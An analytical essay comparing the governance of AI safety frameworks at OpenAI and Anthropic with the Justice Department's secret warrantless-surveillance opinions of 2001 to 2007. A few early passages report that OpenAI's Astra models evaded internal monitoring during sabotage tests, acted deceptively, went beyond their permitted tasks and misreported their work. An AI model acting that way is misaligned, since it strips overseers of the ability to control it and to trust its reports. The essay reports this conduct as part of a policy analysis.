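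Whoever controls the date of a determination also controls when the duties attached to it begin. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, but it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before the formal designation. In May, OpenAI had written that it sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it had done so here, the duty to halt development would have applied from 7 August, unless the company had already specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI did put new safety requirements in place before the restart, so the delay in designation may have made no practical difference.

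Under the framework, releasing Astra also required a judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections back up those refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitoring when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. An outsider cannot tell whether the chief executive or a designee judged the safeguards sufficient, or whether the SAG agreed.

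By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

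Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The formal power again belonged to the chief executive or a designee, who could have been Jain. It is also unclear which standard the model failed to meet. Under the framework, deception and failure to follow instructions can be evidence that safeguards against misalignment are inadequate, so the SAG could have made a formal finding against the model. OpenAI could equally have applied a separate standard for product quality. By November, OpenAI was describing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

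Shelving a flagship model a few weeks before launch is good evidence that safety staff have influence at OpenAI. It doesn't show that their findings bind the chief executive, because as far as outsiders know, he agreed with them. A clearer test would be a SAG recommendation against a release that the chief executive wanted. OLC faced a conflict like that over Libya, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly had one.

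### What a company ruling does for an employee

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had worried in February 2026 about using GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company without the misalignment safeguards, and a manager had pointed to the company's reading of the framework. That reading would probably settle the matter internally, and OpenAI would find it awkward to discipline the engineer later for following it. The engineer would get much less protection from it outside the company.

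A company's approval does not prevent prosecution. The constitutional rule that protects people who rely on official advice applies only when the advice comes from the government, and an RSO or SAG member is a private employee. Advice from the company's lawyers can help a defendant in some criminal cases, because it may show that the defendant did not mean to break the law. But a ruling on a safety framework is usually an interpretation of company policy, not legal advice, and an action can comply with that policy and still be a crime.

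California gives employees some financial protection. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by obeying the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employees believed at the time that the directions were unlawful. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an engineer who relied honestly on an internal ruling could have a claim for reimbursement after a lawsuit. As with the interrogation opinions, the protection depends on what the person believed, so a ruling that the engineer privately thought was absurd would offer less protection.

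Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. If an RSO tells Anthropic's board that a model complies with the policy, that report can help the directors defend themselves against claims that they neglected their duties to the company. A company's internal findings may therefore protect its directors more than its staff, whereas OLC's opinions mainly protect the officials who carry out a programme.

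Internal interpretations may also help the company. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A careful written interpretation, completed before the company acted, would help show good faith and reasonableness. One written just before a release would be less convincing, and the company would still have to persuade a court that it was reasonable. OLC's clients seldom have to persuade a court, because the Justice Department, which would prosecute them, has already accepted the argument.

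California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A SAG finding that safeguards were sufficient would not bind Bonta. OpenAI could offer the finding as evidence that it took care, but he could also use it to argue that the company knew about the risk.

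The lack of strong legal protection could make internal rulings safer, since employees who might face personal consequences have a reason to question a doubtful one. That effect is probably small at present, because most employees who follow a bad interpretation of a company's safety policy face no personal legal threat. The CIA wanted written assurance because people can go to prison for torture. Breaking a company's safety policy is usually not a crime, and SB 53's penalties fall on the developer rather than its staff.

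## The secret opinions behind warrantless surveillance, 2001 to 2007

President George W. Bush began Stellar Wind, a programme of surveillance without court orders, in October 2001. Officials across the government acted on OLC's advice that it was legal, but hardly any of them were allowed to read that advice. For two and a half years the legal case rested on opinions by one OLC lawyer, John Yoo, and none of his superiors in the office had access to the programme while he worked there.

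Congress ordered a review in 2008, and the inspectors general of five agencies published the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* in July 2009. The fullest account of the legal work is the *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). DOJ OIG (2015) explained that the full report could not be released in 2009 because all of it was secret. A redacted version came out in April 2015, after the *New York Times* sued.

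The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General conducted about eighty interviews. Alberto Gonzales, White House Counsel at the time of the program, gave his side, but Yoo and John Ashcroft, then the Attorney General, refused to take part, and investigators did not get to question David Addington, the Vice President's counsel. Much of the inside story therefore comes from lawyers who came to think Yoo's work was bad.

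### An order first, an opinion later

Soon after the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney asked what more the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could do. Its director, Michael Hayden, replied that it could do nothing more without new authority. Addington drafted an order granting that authority, and Bush signed it on 4 October 2001.

The order covered the content of phone calls and emails, as well as their metadata (records of who contacted whom and when). To intercept content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was involved in international terrorism. Read literally, the order also allowed the NSA to listen to calls between two people inside the United States. Hayden told Addington that he did not want to use that power, partly because the NSA was a foreign intelligence agency, and Addington removed it from the next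 order.

Ashcroft certified the first order "as to form and legality" on the day he learned of the programme. Daniel Levin, one of his advisers, was not in the room, but he told DOJ OIG that Ashcroft had said the document was "pushed in front of" him and he was told to sign it.

OLC had not yet written an opinion on the programme. Yoo's memos of 17 September and 4 October had assessed only a "hypothetical" programme. Gonzales later argued that they covered the real one because the activities they approved were broader than those in the programme. Yoo's first opinion on Stellar Wind itself is dated 2 November 2001, when the programme had been running for four weeks and Bush was signing the second order. Yoo noted in it that it had not gone through OLC's usual editing and review because of the secrecy and time pressure.

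The delay mattered because FISA makes unauthorised surveillance a crime. OLC could have told the White House in September not to start, but by November, finding the surveillance unlawful would have meant concluding that the President had ordered a crime and the Attorney General had approved it.

Bush signed 43 of these orders in all, mostly 30 to 45 days apart. For each renewal, intelligence officials assessed the current terrorist threat. The CIA prepared these assessments in the early years, according to the Offices of the Inspectors General. The Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense then recommended renewal, OLC reviewed the recommendation, the Attorney General certified the order and the President signed it.

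No law required the Attorney General's certification. Gonzales told DOJ OIG that the certification reassured the NSA, which was doing something new, and that it would have political value if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated.

Every few weeks, when the programme came up for renewal, OLC reviewed whether the threat was still serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. This legal review did not require anyone to reconsider whether Yoo had been right about FISA. Ashcroft had certified the programme about twenty times by December 2003. Yoo certified an order himself in April 2003, confirming the legality of a programme that rested on his own legal theory.

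### Who was kept out

According to Gonzales, Bush personally decided which lawyers and other non-operational officials could know about the programme. James Comey, who became Deputy Attorney General in December 2003, described Addington as the programme's gatekeeper. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access: Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, who ran the office that took surveillance applications to the FISA court.

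Jay Bybee headed OLC from November 2001 to March 2003 but was never given access to the surveillance programme. He told DOJ OIG that he did not know Yoo was working alone on a secret programme, and that he was "surprised" and "a little disappointed" to learn of it from the press. Normally two OLC deputies review an opinion before the head of the office approves it, but Yoo's surveillance opinions received neither the review nor the approval. In his 2006 memoir, *War by Other Means*, Yoo acknowledged that the secrecy put him in a difficult position because he could not discuss some matters with his superiors or get help from the office's other lawyers.

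Ashcroft asked for access for his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, David Ayres, but neither got it. Gonzales recalled Ashcroft complaining that this was inconvenient, though he said he never had the impression that it harmed the department's legal advice.

The NSA's lawyers knew about the programme but could not see the opinion that justified it. Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, asked Addington for a copy a few weeks after the first order. Addington refused and read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure phone line. In late 2003 the NSA's inspector general asked for the opinions so he could audit the programme, and Addington refused him too.

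Another NSA lawyer told DOJ OIG that he had felt no need to read the opinions. He cared instead about whether "Justice was comfortable with it". OLC's authority normally works this way, and it usually saves time. Here it meant that the people who knew what the NSA was doing never compared it with what OLC had approved.

Baker learned of the programme almost by accident. An FBI colleague told him that "there is something spooky going on". He then noticed "strange, unattributed" language in an application to the FISA court, and the FBI would not explain the language. Levin pressed the White House to give Baker access, which he received in January 2002. The White House at first rejected the idea of telling the court. It relented after Baker refused to handle an application containing information from the programme, but it told only the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, and later his successor,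 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly.

Yoo explained the legal case for the surveillance to Judge Kollar-Kotelly in a 2002 letter. Benton's *Classified 2002 Letter on NSA Eavesdropping Is Made Public* reports that the letter appears to follow his November 2001 opinion, including its acknowledgement of a conflict with FISA. One judge on the FISA court therefore saw the theory, but she had no case before her in which to rule on it.

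### Yoo's argument that FISA could not bind the President

Yoo acknowledged that the first order was "in tension with FISA". But he argued that the President's constitutional role as commander in chief included the power to conduct surveillance without warrants to protect national security. If FISA took that power away, he wrote, it would be unconstitutional.

Yoo then relied on a rule for statutes with two possible meanings. If one meaning would raise a serious constitutional problem, courts adopt the other unless Congress plainly intended the first. He claimed that FISA contained no clear statement restricting the President in national security matters. He therefore read it as a "safe harbor", meaning that surveillance under a court order was certain to be legal, but the government did not have to get an order.

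Yoo still had to address the Fourth Amendment. He compared intercepting international calls to searching people at the border, and cited cases in which the Supreme Court had allowed searches without warrants, such as drug tests and checkpoints for drunk drivers. He reasoned that the government's interest in preventing another attack was at least as strong as in those cases. A page that DOJ OIG (2016) released with fewer redactions shows that he also saw a practical problem with using FISA for the programme, because applications had to describe the "places" or facilities that a target used.

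The idea of an inherent presidential power was not absurd. In November 2002 the FISA court's court of review assumed, in passing, that the President had such a power and that FISA could not encroach on it. The weakest step in Yoo's argument is his claim that Congress had not spoken clearly. He dismissed FISA's exclusivity provision by writing that the statute "purports to be" exclusive. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in October 2003, thought Yoo had asserted the constitutional point without really analyzing how the Constitution divides power between the President and Congress.

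Yoo also left out section 1811 of title 50, which was hard to reconcile with his argument. It lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after Congress declares war. Congress had therefore presumably considered wartime and decided that a court order was necessary after those fifteen days.

The other major omission was *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Yoo did not discuss the case in any of his three memos of autumn 2001. He argued in his memoir that it was about labour disputes, which are Congress's business, rather than wartime intelligence. That is a respectable argument, but he should have made it in the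 memos, where a client could have seen that the point was contested.

OLC eventually disowned the claim about FISA. Yoo had repeated it in a 2002 opinion. In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, who was then running the office, addressed that opinion and wrote that the claim was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

### Philbin and Goldsmith reread the opinions

After Yoo left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin, another OLC deputy, took over advising Ashcroft on renewals. Addington told Philbin not to discuss the programme with Baker. Philbin could have checked the latest threat assessment and otherwise relied on the existing opinions. Goldsmith later said that 99 lawyers out of 100 in Philbin's position would have relied on them.

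Philbin read the opinions and saw that Yoo had not mentioned the fifteen-day provision. He then found factual mistakes in a summary Yoo had written of the programme, which convinced him that "the whole legal analysis was screwed up". Philbin had been a telecommunications lawyer, and he visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the collection worked.

In August he told Ashcroft that the reasoning was bad but the conclusions would probably survive, so Ashcroft could keep certifying the programme while he wrote a new opinion. Goldsmith got access on 17 November and joined the work. He too advised Ashcroft to sign, in December 2003 and January 2004. He considered Yoo's opinions flawed but had not concluded that the programme was illegal.

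Comey told the Justice Department's inspector general that he and his colleagues were applying a lower standard than usual. OLC looks for the best view of the law when it reviews a proposed action, but Comey thought reasonable arguments were enough to continue one already under way. Goldsmith said OLC almost never reviews a running programme, because the pressure "to say 'yes' to the President" would inevitably lower the standard. The four-week delay in 2001 was therefore still affecting the legal advice two years later.

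They changed their minds after Gonzales asked Goldsmith, on 5 March 2004, for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith compared the opinions with what the NSA was doing and found that they did not. Yoo had described some of the collection inaccurately and incompletely, so part of the programme had never had a proper legal opinion behind it. Goldsmith said that this was when the "presumption in favor of legality flipped".

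He and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington the next day. By then Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey was exercising his powers. The current order was due to expire on 11 March.

### The hospital and the unsigned order

The White House spent 9 March trying to change the lawyers' minds. Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a "30-day bridge" until Ashcroft recovered, and Goldsmith refused. At a later meeting NSA analysts presented the programme's successes, and Cheney told Comey that he was risking thousands of lives. Comey offered to approve part of the programme, but the White House refused. Goldsmith recalled that at some point during these days Addington told him that if he narrowed the programme he would "have the blood of 100,000 American lives on his hands".

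The next afternoon Cheney and other officials briefed eight congressional leaders. No one from the Justice Department attended. Gonzales's notes, written some days later, describe support for continuing, but three of the Democrats present later disputed that there was a consensus. Gonzales told DOJ OIG that Bush then sent him and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to see Ashcroft. Ashcroft was in intensive care after surgery the day before.

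Ashcroft's staff warned Comey, who was on his way home. He had his driver turn on the emergency lights, and he ran up the hospital stairs to get there first. He also called Robert Mueller, the FBI director, and asked him to come and witness Ashcroft's condition. Ayres told the FBI agents guarding Ashcroft not to let the Secret Service remove Comey from the room.

In Senate testimony in 2007, Comey described what happened next. Gonzales arrived with an envelope and asked for Ashcroft's approval. Ashcroft raised his head, gave his objections in detail, and said his view did not matter because Comey was the acting Attorney General. Gonzales and Card left. According to Mueller's notes, Ashcroft also complained that evening that the White House's secrecy rules had barred him from getting the legal advice he needed.

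Bush renewed the programme on 11 March without the Justice Department's approval. Gonzales signed the certification in Ashcroft's place, the only time in 43 orders. The new order also contained a finding by the President that it and all the earlier orders were lawful.

Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* in 2015 that the order also tried to reconcile the earlier orders with the NSA's practice. Those orders allowed the agency to acquire metadata only if the communication had a foreign end or no known American party, but it had been collecting domestic records in bulk. Under the new text, the agency counted as "acquiring" a record only when it searched for and retrieved it. This interpretation applied retroactively, as did OpenAI's February 2026 note about what its cybersecurity row had always meant.

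Comey drafted a resignation letter, and Mueller, Goldsmith and Philbin were prepared to resign too. On 12 March Bush met Comey and then Mueller, and told Mueller that the Justice Department should do what it thought necessary to put the programme on a sound legal footing. Gonzales still wrote to Comey a few days later that the President had "addressed definitively" for the executive branch what the law meant. Gonzales was probably right that the President has the last word inside the executive. Bush changed the programme anyway, and DOJ OIG links the change to the prospect of mass resignations.

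Bush changed only part of the program. On 19 March he limited the interception of content to al Qaeda, its affiliates and other terrorist groups that he had found to be in armed conflict with the United States and to threaten attacks inside it. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which the *Guardian* published in 2013, he also ended the bulk collection of email metadata, and the agency stopped on 26 March. The NSA continued, without court orders, to intercept international calls and emails and to collect phone records in bulk. Comey had told his staff to keep cooperating with the NSA in the meantime.

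### Goldsmith's opinion of 6 May 2004

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004), which replaced Yoo's work, runs to more than a hundred pages. Yoo had begun with the President's powers, but Goldsmith began with a resolution Congress passed a week after the attacks of 2001. It authorised the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Because armies have long intercepted enemy communications, Goldsmith read the resolution as permission to intercept al Qaeda's, despite FISA.

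| | Yoo, 2 November 2001 | Goldsmith, 6 May 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Why FISA does not forbid the surveillance | FISA is an optional procedure and does not clearly restrict the President | Congress authorised the surveillance when it authorised force |
| If that argument fails | FISA is unconstitutional if it restricts him | The 2001 resolution makes the law ambiguous, so read it to avoid a constitutional problem; failing that, FISA is unconstitutional as applied to enemy communications in this war |
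| The fifteen-day wartime provision | Not mentioned | Cited and addressed |
| Whose communications | Those of people involved in international terrorism | Those of al Qaeda and of other terrorist groups in armed conflict with the United States |

The two opinions are closer than their openings suggest, because Goldsmith kept a version of Yoo's constitutional claim as a last resort. But his main theory, based on Congress's resolution, could justify only the surveillance that the resolution covered, while Yoo's could justify any surveillance the President thought necessary for national security.

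Goldsmith's main argument is still open to a strong objection. The resolution does not mention surveillance, and it seems odd that it should allow the President years of surveillance without court orders when a more formal declaration of war allows him only fifteen days. The Justice Department later answered that FISA allowed Congress to authorise more by another statute, and that the resolution was that statute.

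The Supreme Court's decisions support both sides. In June 2004, in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, it accepted that the resolution authorised the detention of an American captured in Afghanistan, although the text does not mention detention either. Two years later, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, it refused to read the same resolution as overriding Congress's limits on military trials. Surveillance looks more like the second case because FISA's rules are so specific. Even so, readers of Goldsmith's opinion could identify the difficult provision and argue about it, while Yoo's readers could do so only if they already knew the statute.

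### Secrecy, a single author and pressure

The factual errors came mainly from secrecy. NSA lawyers knew how the collection worked, and Goldsmith thought they might have spotted the errors early if Addington had let them read the opinions. The errors lasted more than two years, and Philbin found them by going to the agency and asking questions.

Having a single author better explains why the opinions left out relevant law. The fifteen-day provision is in FISA itself, and *Youngstown* is one of the best-known cases on presidential power, so noticing that either was missing required no classified information. Philbin saw that the fifteen-day provision was missing soon after he began reading, so OLC's ordinary review by a second deputy would probably have caught the omission in 2001. DOJ OIG concluded that giving only one of the department's lawyers access had prevented a thorough and accurate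 analysis.

But more readers would not necessarily have produced a sound opinion. At least three OLC lawyers, including Bybee and Philbin, worked on or supervised the interrogation opinions of the same period, and Yoo also consulted lawyers in the Criminal Division and other agencies. OLC later withdrew much of the reasoning in those opinions too. A second reader is good at finding a provision the author missed, but may well share the author's view of presidential power.

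Pressure explains Ashcroft's signatures better than it explains Yoo's opinions. Ashcroft certified a programme he had just heard of, and in the winter of 2003 he twice renewed it on the advice of lawyers who already doubted its legal basis. There is little sign that anyone had to pressure Yoo, who by his own account shared the administration's constitutional philosophy. Bybee called him "the White House's guy" on national security. The choice of Yoo as the lawyer better explains his opinions, which is a problem of independence more than of pressure.

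Secrecy also made the pressure harder to resist. Goldsmith wanted Comey, the Deputy Attorney General, to have access partly because he needed Comey's help to persuade the White House. Addington and Gonzales "bristled" at the request. Comey got access on 17 February 2004, three weeks before the confrontation. If the White House had delayed his access by another month, Goldsmith and Philbin's only informed superior during the confrontation might have been Attorney General Ashcroft, who was in intensive care.

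### Disclosure and the move to court orders

The *New York Times* revealed the interception of calls and emails on 16 December 2005. Bush confirmed that part of the programme the next day, but his administration did not confirm the collection of metadata. In January 2006 the Justice Department published a long legal defence based mainly on the 2001 resolution. The public therefore debated an argument close to Goldsmith's, while the original legal argument for the programme stayed secret. When the department's professional responsibility office tried to examine the lawyers' conduct in 2006, Bush at first refused its investigators security clearances.

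By then the move to court orders had begun. In July 2004 Kollar-Kotelly allowed the collection of email metadata, which had stopped in March, to resume. According to the NSA inspector general's draft, her order gave the agency essentially the same power to collect in bulk as before, with some new limits on its sources and on who could see the data. The FISA court approved the collection of phone records in May 2006 and the interception of content in January 2007. Bush's last order expired on 1 February 2007.

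Under the orders, a judge could now set conditions and hear about violations, and DOJ OIG recorded violations of both metadata orders. The orders added little openness, since the court approved bulk collection in secret and relied on its own broad readings of the law. In April 2007 another of its judges, Roger Vinson, declined to accept the legal theory behind the January order on content. The administration then asked Congress for the kind of law it had chosen not to seek in 2001. In August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which allowed surveillance of people abroad without individual court orders.

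## Independence from those who want the answer

Choosing a lawyer who already agrees, as the White House did with Yoo, is one way to get the answer one wants, and there are others. How independent an interpreter is depends on at least five questions:

1. Who appoints the interpreter?
2. Who can remove the interpreter?
3. What does the interpreter gain from a yes, in money or career?
4. Does the interpreter also carry out the policy?
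5. Who frames the question and supplies the facts?

An interpreter who also carries out the policy has a reason to avoid a strict reading, which would make their own job harder and might show that their past work broke the rule. It also matters who frames the question, because even a fearless interpreter can answer only the questions they are asked. Federal judges have life tenure, but the FISA court had no chance to rule on Stellar Wind in 2001 because nobody filed an application.

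### Appointment, removal and promotion at OLC

The President can dismiss the head of OLC without giving a reason, and can leave the office to an acting head, who does not need Senate confirmation. Most OLC lawyers below the head and deputies are not political appointees.

Presidents rarely have to use the power of dismissal, and a lawyer who is ready to leave can use resignation as leverage against them, though only once. In his memoir, Goldsmith described withdrawing the August 2002 interrogation opinion in June 2004 and resigning at the same time. He expected the White House would find it hard to reverse the decision without seeming to have forced him out.

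OLC lawyers have no financial stake in the programmes they review, so their main potential gain is promotion. Bybee signed the August 2002 opinion while the Senate was considering his nomination to a federal appeals court. Nothing shows that the nomination affected his advice, but President Bush, who had nominated him, also wanted the answer.

Steven Bradbury's case is more troubling. He became acting head of OLC in early 2005, after Daniel Levin left the post without being nominated. The *New York Times* reported in October 2007 that the White House had decided to watch Bradbury's work for a month or two before nominating him, in effect a trial period. In May 2005 he signed opinions finding the CIA's interrogation techniques lawful, and Bush nominated him in June. Bradbury may have believed every word of the opinions, but outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer's opinions were shaped by a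 trial period, and perhaps the lawyer can't either.

OLC does better on separating legal advice from implementation, since its lawyers normally don't carry out the policies they review. Yoo's certification of a surveillance order was an exception. OLC does badly on how questions are framed. Yoo's early memos answered a question about a hypothetical programme, and his later ones described the real programme inaccurately.

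### Neutral judge or advocate?

A private lawyer is allowed to look for the best argument for what a client wants to do, while a judge is supposed to find the best answer, whoever benefits. OLC's work combines the two roles. After the interrogation opinions leaked, nineteen of its former lawyers, mostly from the Clinton years, tried to define the balance in *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004). They rejected the advocate's role for advice on planned government action, even when honest advice would block a policy the President badly wants. Moss had also rejected that role in 2000.

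However, they did not want OLC to act as a court. They thought its work should reflect the views of the President in office, and that its lawyers should suggest lawful ways to reach the administration's goals. They also wanted OLC to stay on good terms with the White House Counsel, because officials might otherwise avoid asking about the policies they cared about most. They recommended that agencies frame their requests specifically and in writing, with the relevant facts and their own legal views.

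All of this depends on professional habit. Dellinger and colleagues left appointment and removal unchanged, so a President who preferred an advocate could still appoint one.

### Ackerman's tribunal and Morrison's reply

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, thought habit was too weak to keep such lawyers independent. In *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), he argued that lawyers whom a President has chosen for loyalty will tend to find the President's plans lawful, especially in a crisis. They then write up the conclusion in the style of a judicial opinion, which gives it a public authority it hasn't earned. By the time courts review the programme, if they do at all, it is already established.

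He proposed a Supreme Executive Tribunal inside the executive branch. The President would nominate its nine judges and the Senate would confirm them for staggered twelve-year terms, so a President would fill only three seats in a four-year term. The long terms would remove the threat of dismissal, and the staggering would weaken the power of appointment. The judges would also hear both sides before ruling, which would help with framing because someone other than the client could point out a missing fact or statute.

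Trevor Morrison replied to Ackerman in *Constitutional Alarmism*, a 2011 review in the *Harvard Law Review*, before criticizing the Libya process later that year. He agreed with Ackerman that courts seldom settle these questions and that OLC's answers carry great weight, but he disputed two of Ackerman's premises.

Ackerman argued that OLC reliably gives Presidents what they want. Morrison disagreed, saying that OLC has a strong culture of following its own precedents, including those of the other party's administrations, and does refuse its clients. The published opinions can't really settle this, because they leave out many refusals as well as approvals such as Yoo's of Stellar Wind. Dellinger and colleagues advised OLC to keep a refusal confidential if the client drops the plan and wants confidentiality.

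The other premise was that a more independent body would restrain Presidents more. Morrison replied that OLC depends on being asked. He argued that officials bring it difficult plans early because they trust it, and that they might bring fewer to a tribunal of strangers. Stellar Wind supports his argument. The FISA court was made up of independent judges and had been set up for this kind of surveillance, yet the White House bypassed it. Ackerman's side can make the decent reply that the White House felt able to do so only because a friendly lawyer had said it could. If the tribunal alone could give that assurance, the White House would have had no friendly opinion to rely on. But somebody would still have had to bring the case to the tribunal, and hardly anyone who knew about the programme was inclined to.

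Ackerman's proposal has probably become harder to adopt since 2010, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down limits on the President's power to remove executive officials.

An interpreter's independence depends mainly on whether the people who want a yes have to ask. Morrison's worry is serious when asking is optional, because the interpreter then has to stay welcome to be useful. If a rule requires them to ask, the interpreter can be unwelcome and still be consulted. Anthropic requires its RSO to approve every Risk Report, so in principle it could appoint a complete outsider who would still be consulted. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG, so the SAG's problem is closer to OLC's.

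### The RSO as co-founder

Anthropic chose a senior insider. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Searches found no later appointment, so Kaplan probably still holds the post. In a November 2026 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of the company's safety work, but he did not claim the title. Anthropic's policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" without specifying who makes or can revoke the designation.

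Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering documents disclose Kaplan's stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his holding at the end of September as about 242 million shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the stock opened at $111.50 and then slipped to around $99, which would have cut the value of his holding by about $3 billion within a day. McCandlish's stake is slightly larger, so the RSO has a large financial interest in the company whichever of them holds the post.

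The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That would leave Kaplan about $4 billion at the offer price, though a donor also cares how large the donation is. The founders also agreed not to sell for up to a year after the listing. This prevents Kaplan from selling shares before an RSO decision that hurts the price during that period, but it also gives him a stronger reason to want the price to hold up.

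No OLC lawyer has had a comparable financial stake in an answer. Anthropic itself bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company.

Kaplan, the RSO, also has some power over the board that supervises him. He is one of seven co-founders who jointly control a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the LTBT does not choose. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides.

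One advantage of this is that a chief executive would find it much harder to push aside a co-founder with an equal vote in the company's controlling bloc than a hired compliance officer. Kaplan may well be an RSO who can refuse Dario Amodei, the chief executive. He is independent of his boss in a way that OLC's head is not, but he is much less independent of the company's success. Amodei's signature beside his own does little about that, because Amodei owns about 245 million shares.

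The RSO's duty to carry out the policy creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. If the RSO decided that staff had misread a rule, that would often mean the RSO had overseen the mistake. With the replaced tests of 2024, for instance, the stricter reading would have put the company in breach while the RSO was responsible for carrying out the policy.

Financial pressure does not always favour a finding that a model is below a threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that on 10 November, nine days before trading began, Anthropic told investors it had determined that its threshold for AI-accelerated research was met. The finding appears to go against the company's interest, since the threshold calls for more safeguards. But the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to have AI speed up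 Anthropic's own research. On that reading, the finding was also evidence that the plan was working. A misleading prospectus can also be expensive. Anthropic set its price range the same day and later sold above it. The determination deserves some credit for candour, but it is weak evidence that an RSO would make a finding that threatened the share price.

### How OpenAI chooses the SAG

The SAG depends more on one person. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who wants another year has to remain acceptable to the person the group advises. Bradbury's trial period reportedly lasted a couple of months, while a SAG member is in a similar position for as long as they want to be reappointed.

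The framework has no rule against removing a member mid-term. The members are also employees, and California law generally lets an employer dismiss staff at will, so OpenAI could remove someone from the group by firing them. The framework does not name the members, and their shareholdings are not public. Senior staff very likely have some shares, though, and The Korea Times describes OpenAI as the industry's next major listing.

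The SAG's members are internal safety leaders, so some of them presumably manage the teams that build the safeguards it evaluates. This means they know the subject well but may be judging their own work. The group relies on staff reports to frame the questions it considers, although it can ask for more evidence.

A group has a clear advantage over a single RSO because a member with doubts can look for support among the others. How much this helps depends on whom the chief executive picks. The Senate must confirm OLC's head, whereas nobody outside OpenAI has a say in who joins the SAG.

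### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Both companies have placed people with less to gain above these interpreters. Anthropic did so through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which began in 2023 with a special class of shares. These shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

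Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which says that trustees have no financial stake in the company. CNA reported that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026. His fellow trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. People with careers like these don't need Anthropic's approval. The trustees are more independent than anyone at OLC in how they are appointed and in their financial interests.

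The trustees may be worse at spotting a bad reading of a technical rule. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees also learn about risks largely through briefings from Anthropic, so the company frames much of what they hear, although the trust can order an outside review if it isn't satisfied.

The offering documents limit the trust's powers. It can elect and remove its own directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade those directors to act or replace them with others who would. The trust's share generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters, where the founders have their 50.1%.

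Under the trust's original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through another class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. So although the trustees are financially independent of Anthropic, people with large stakes in the company could take away their power if enough of them agreed.

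### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to oversee himself. He left that September, when the company recast the SSC as an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

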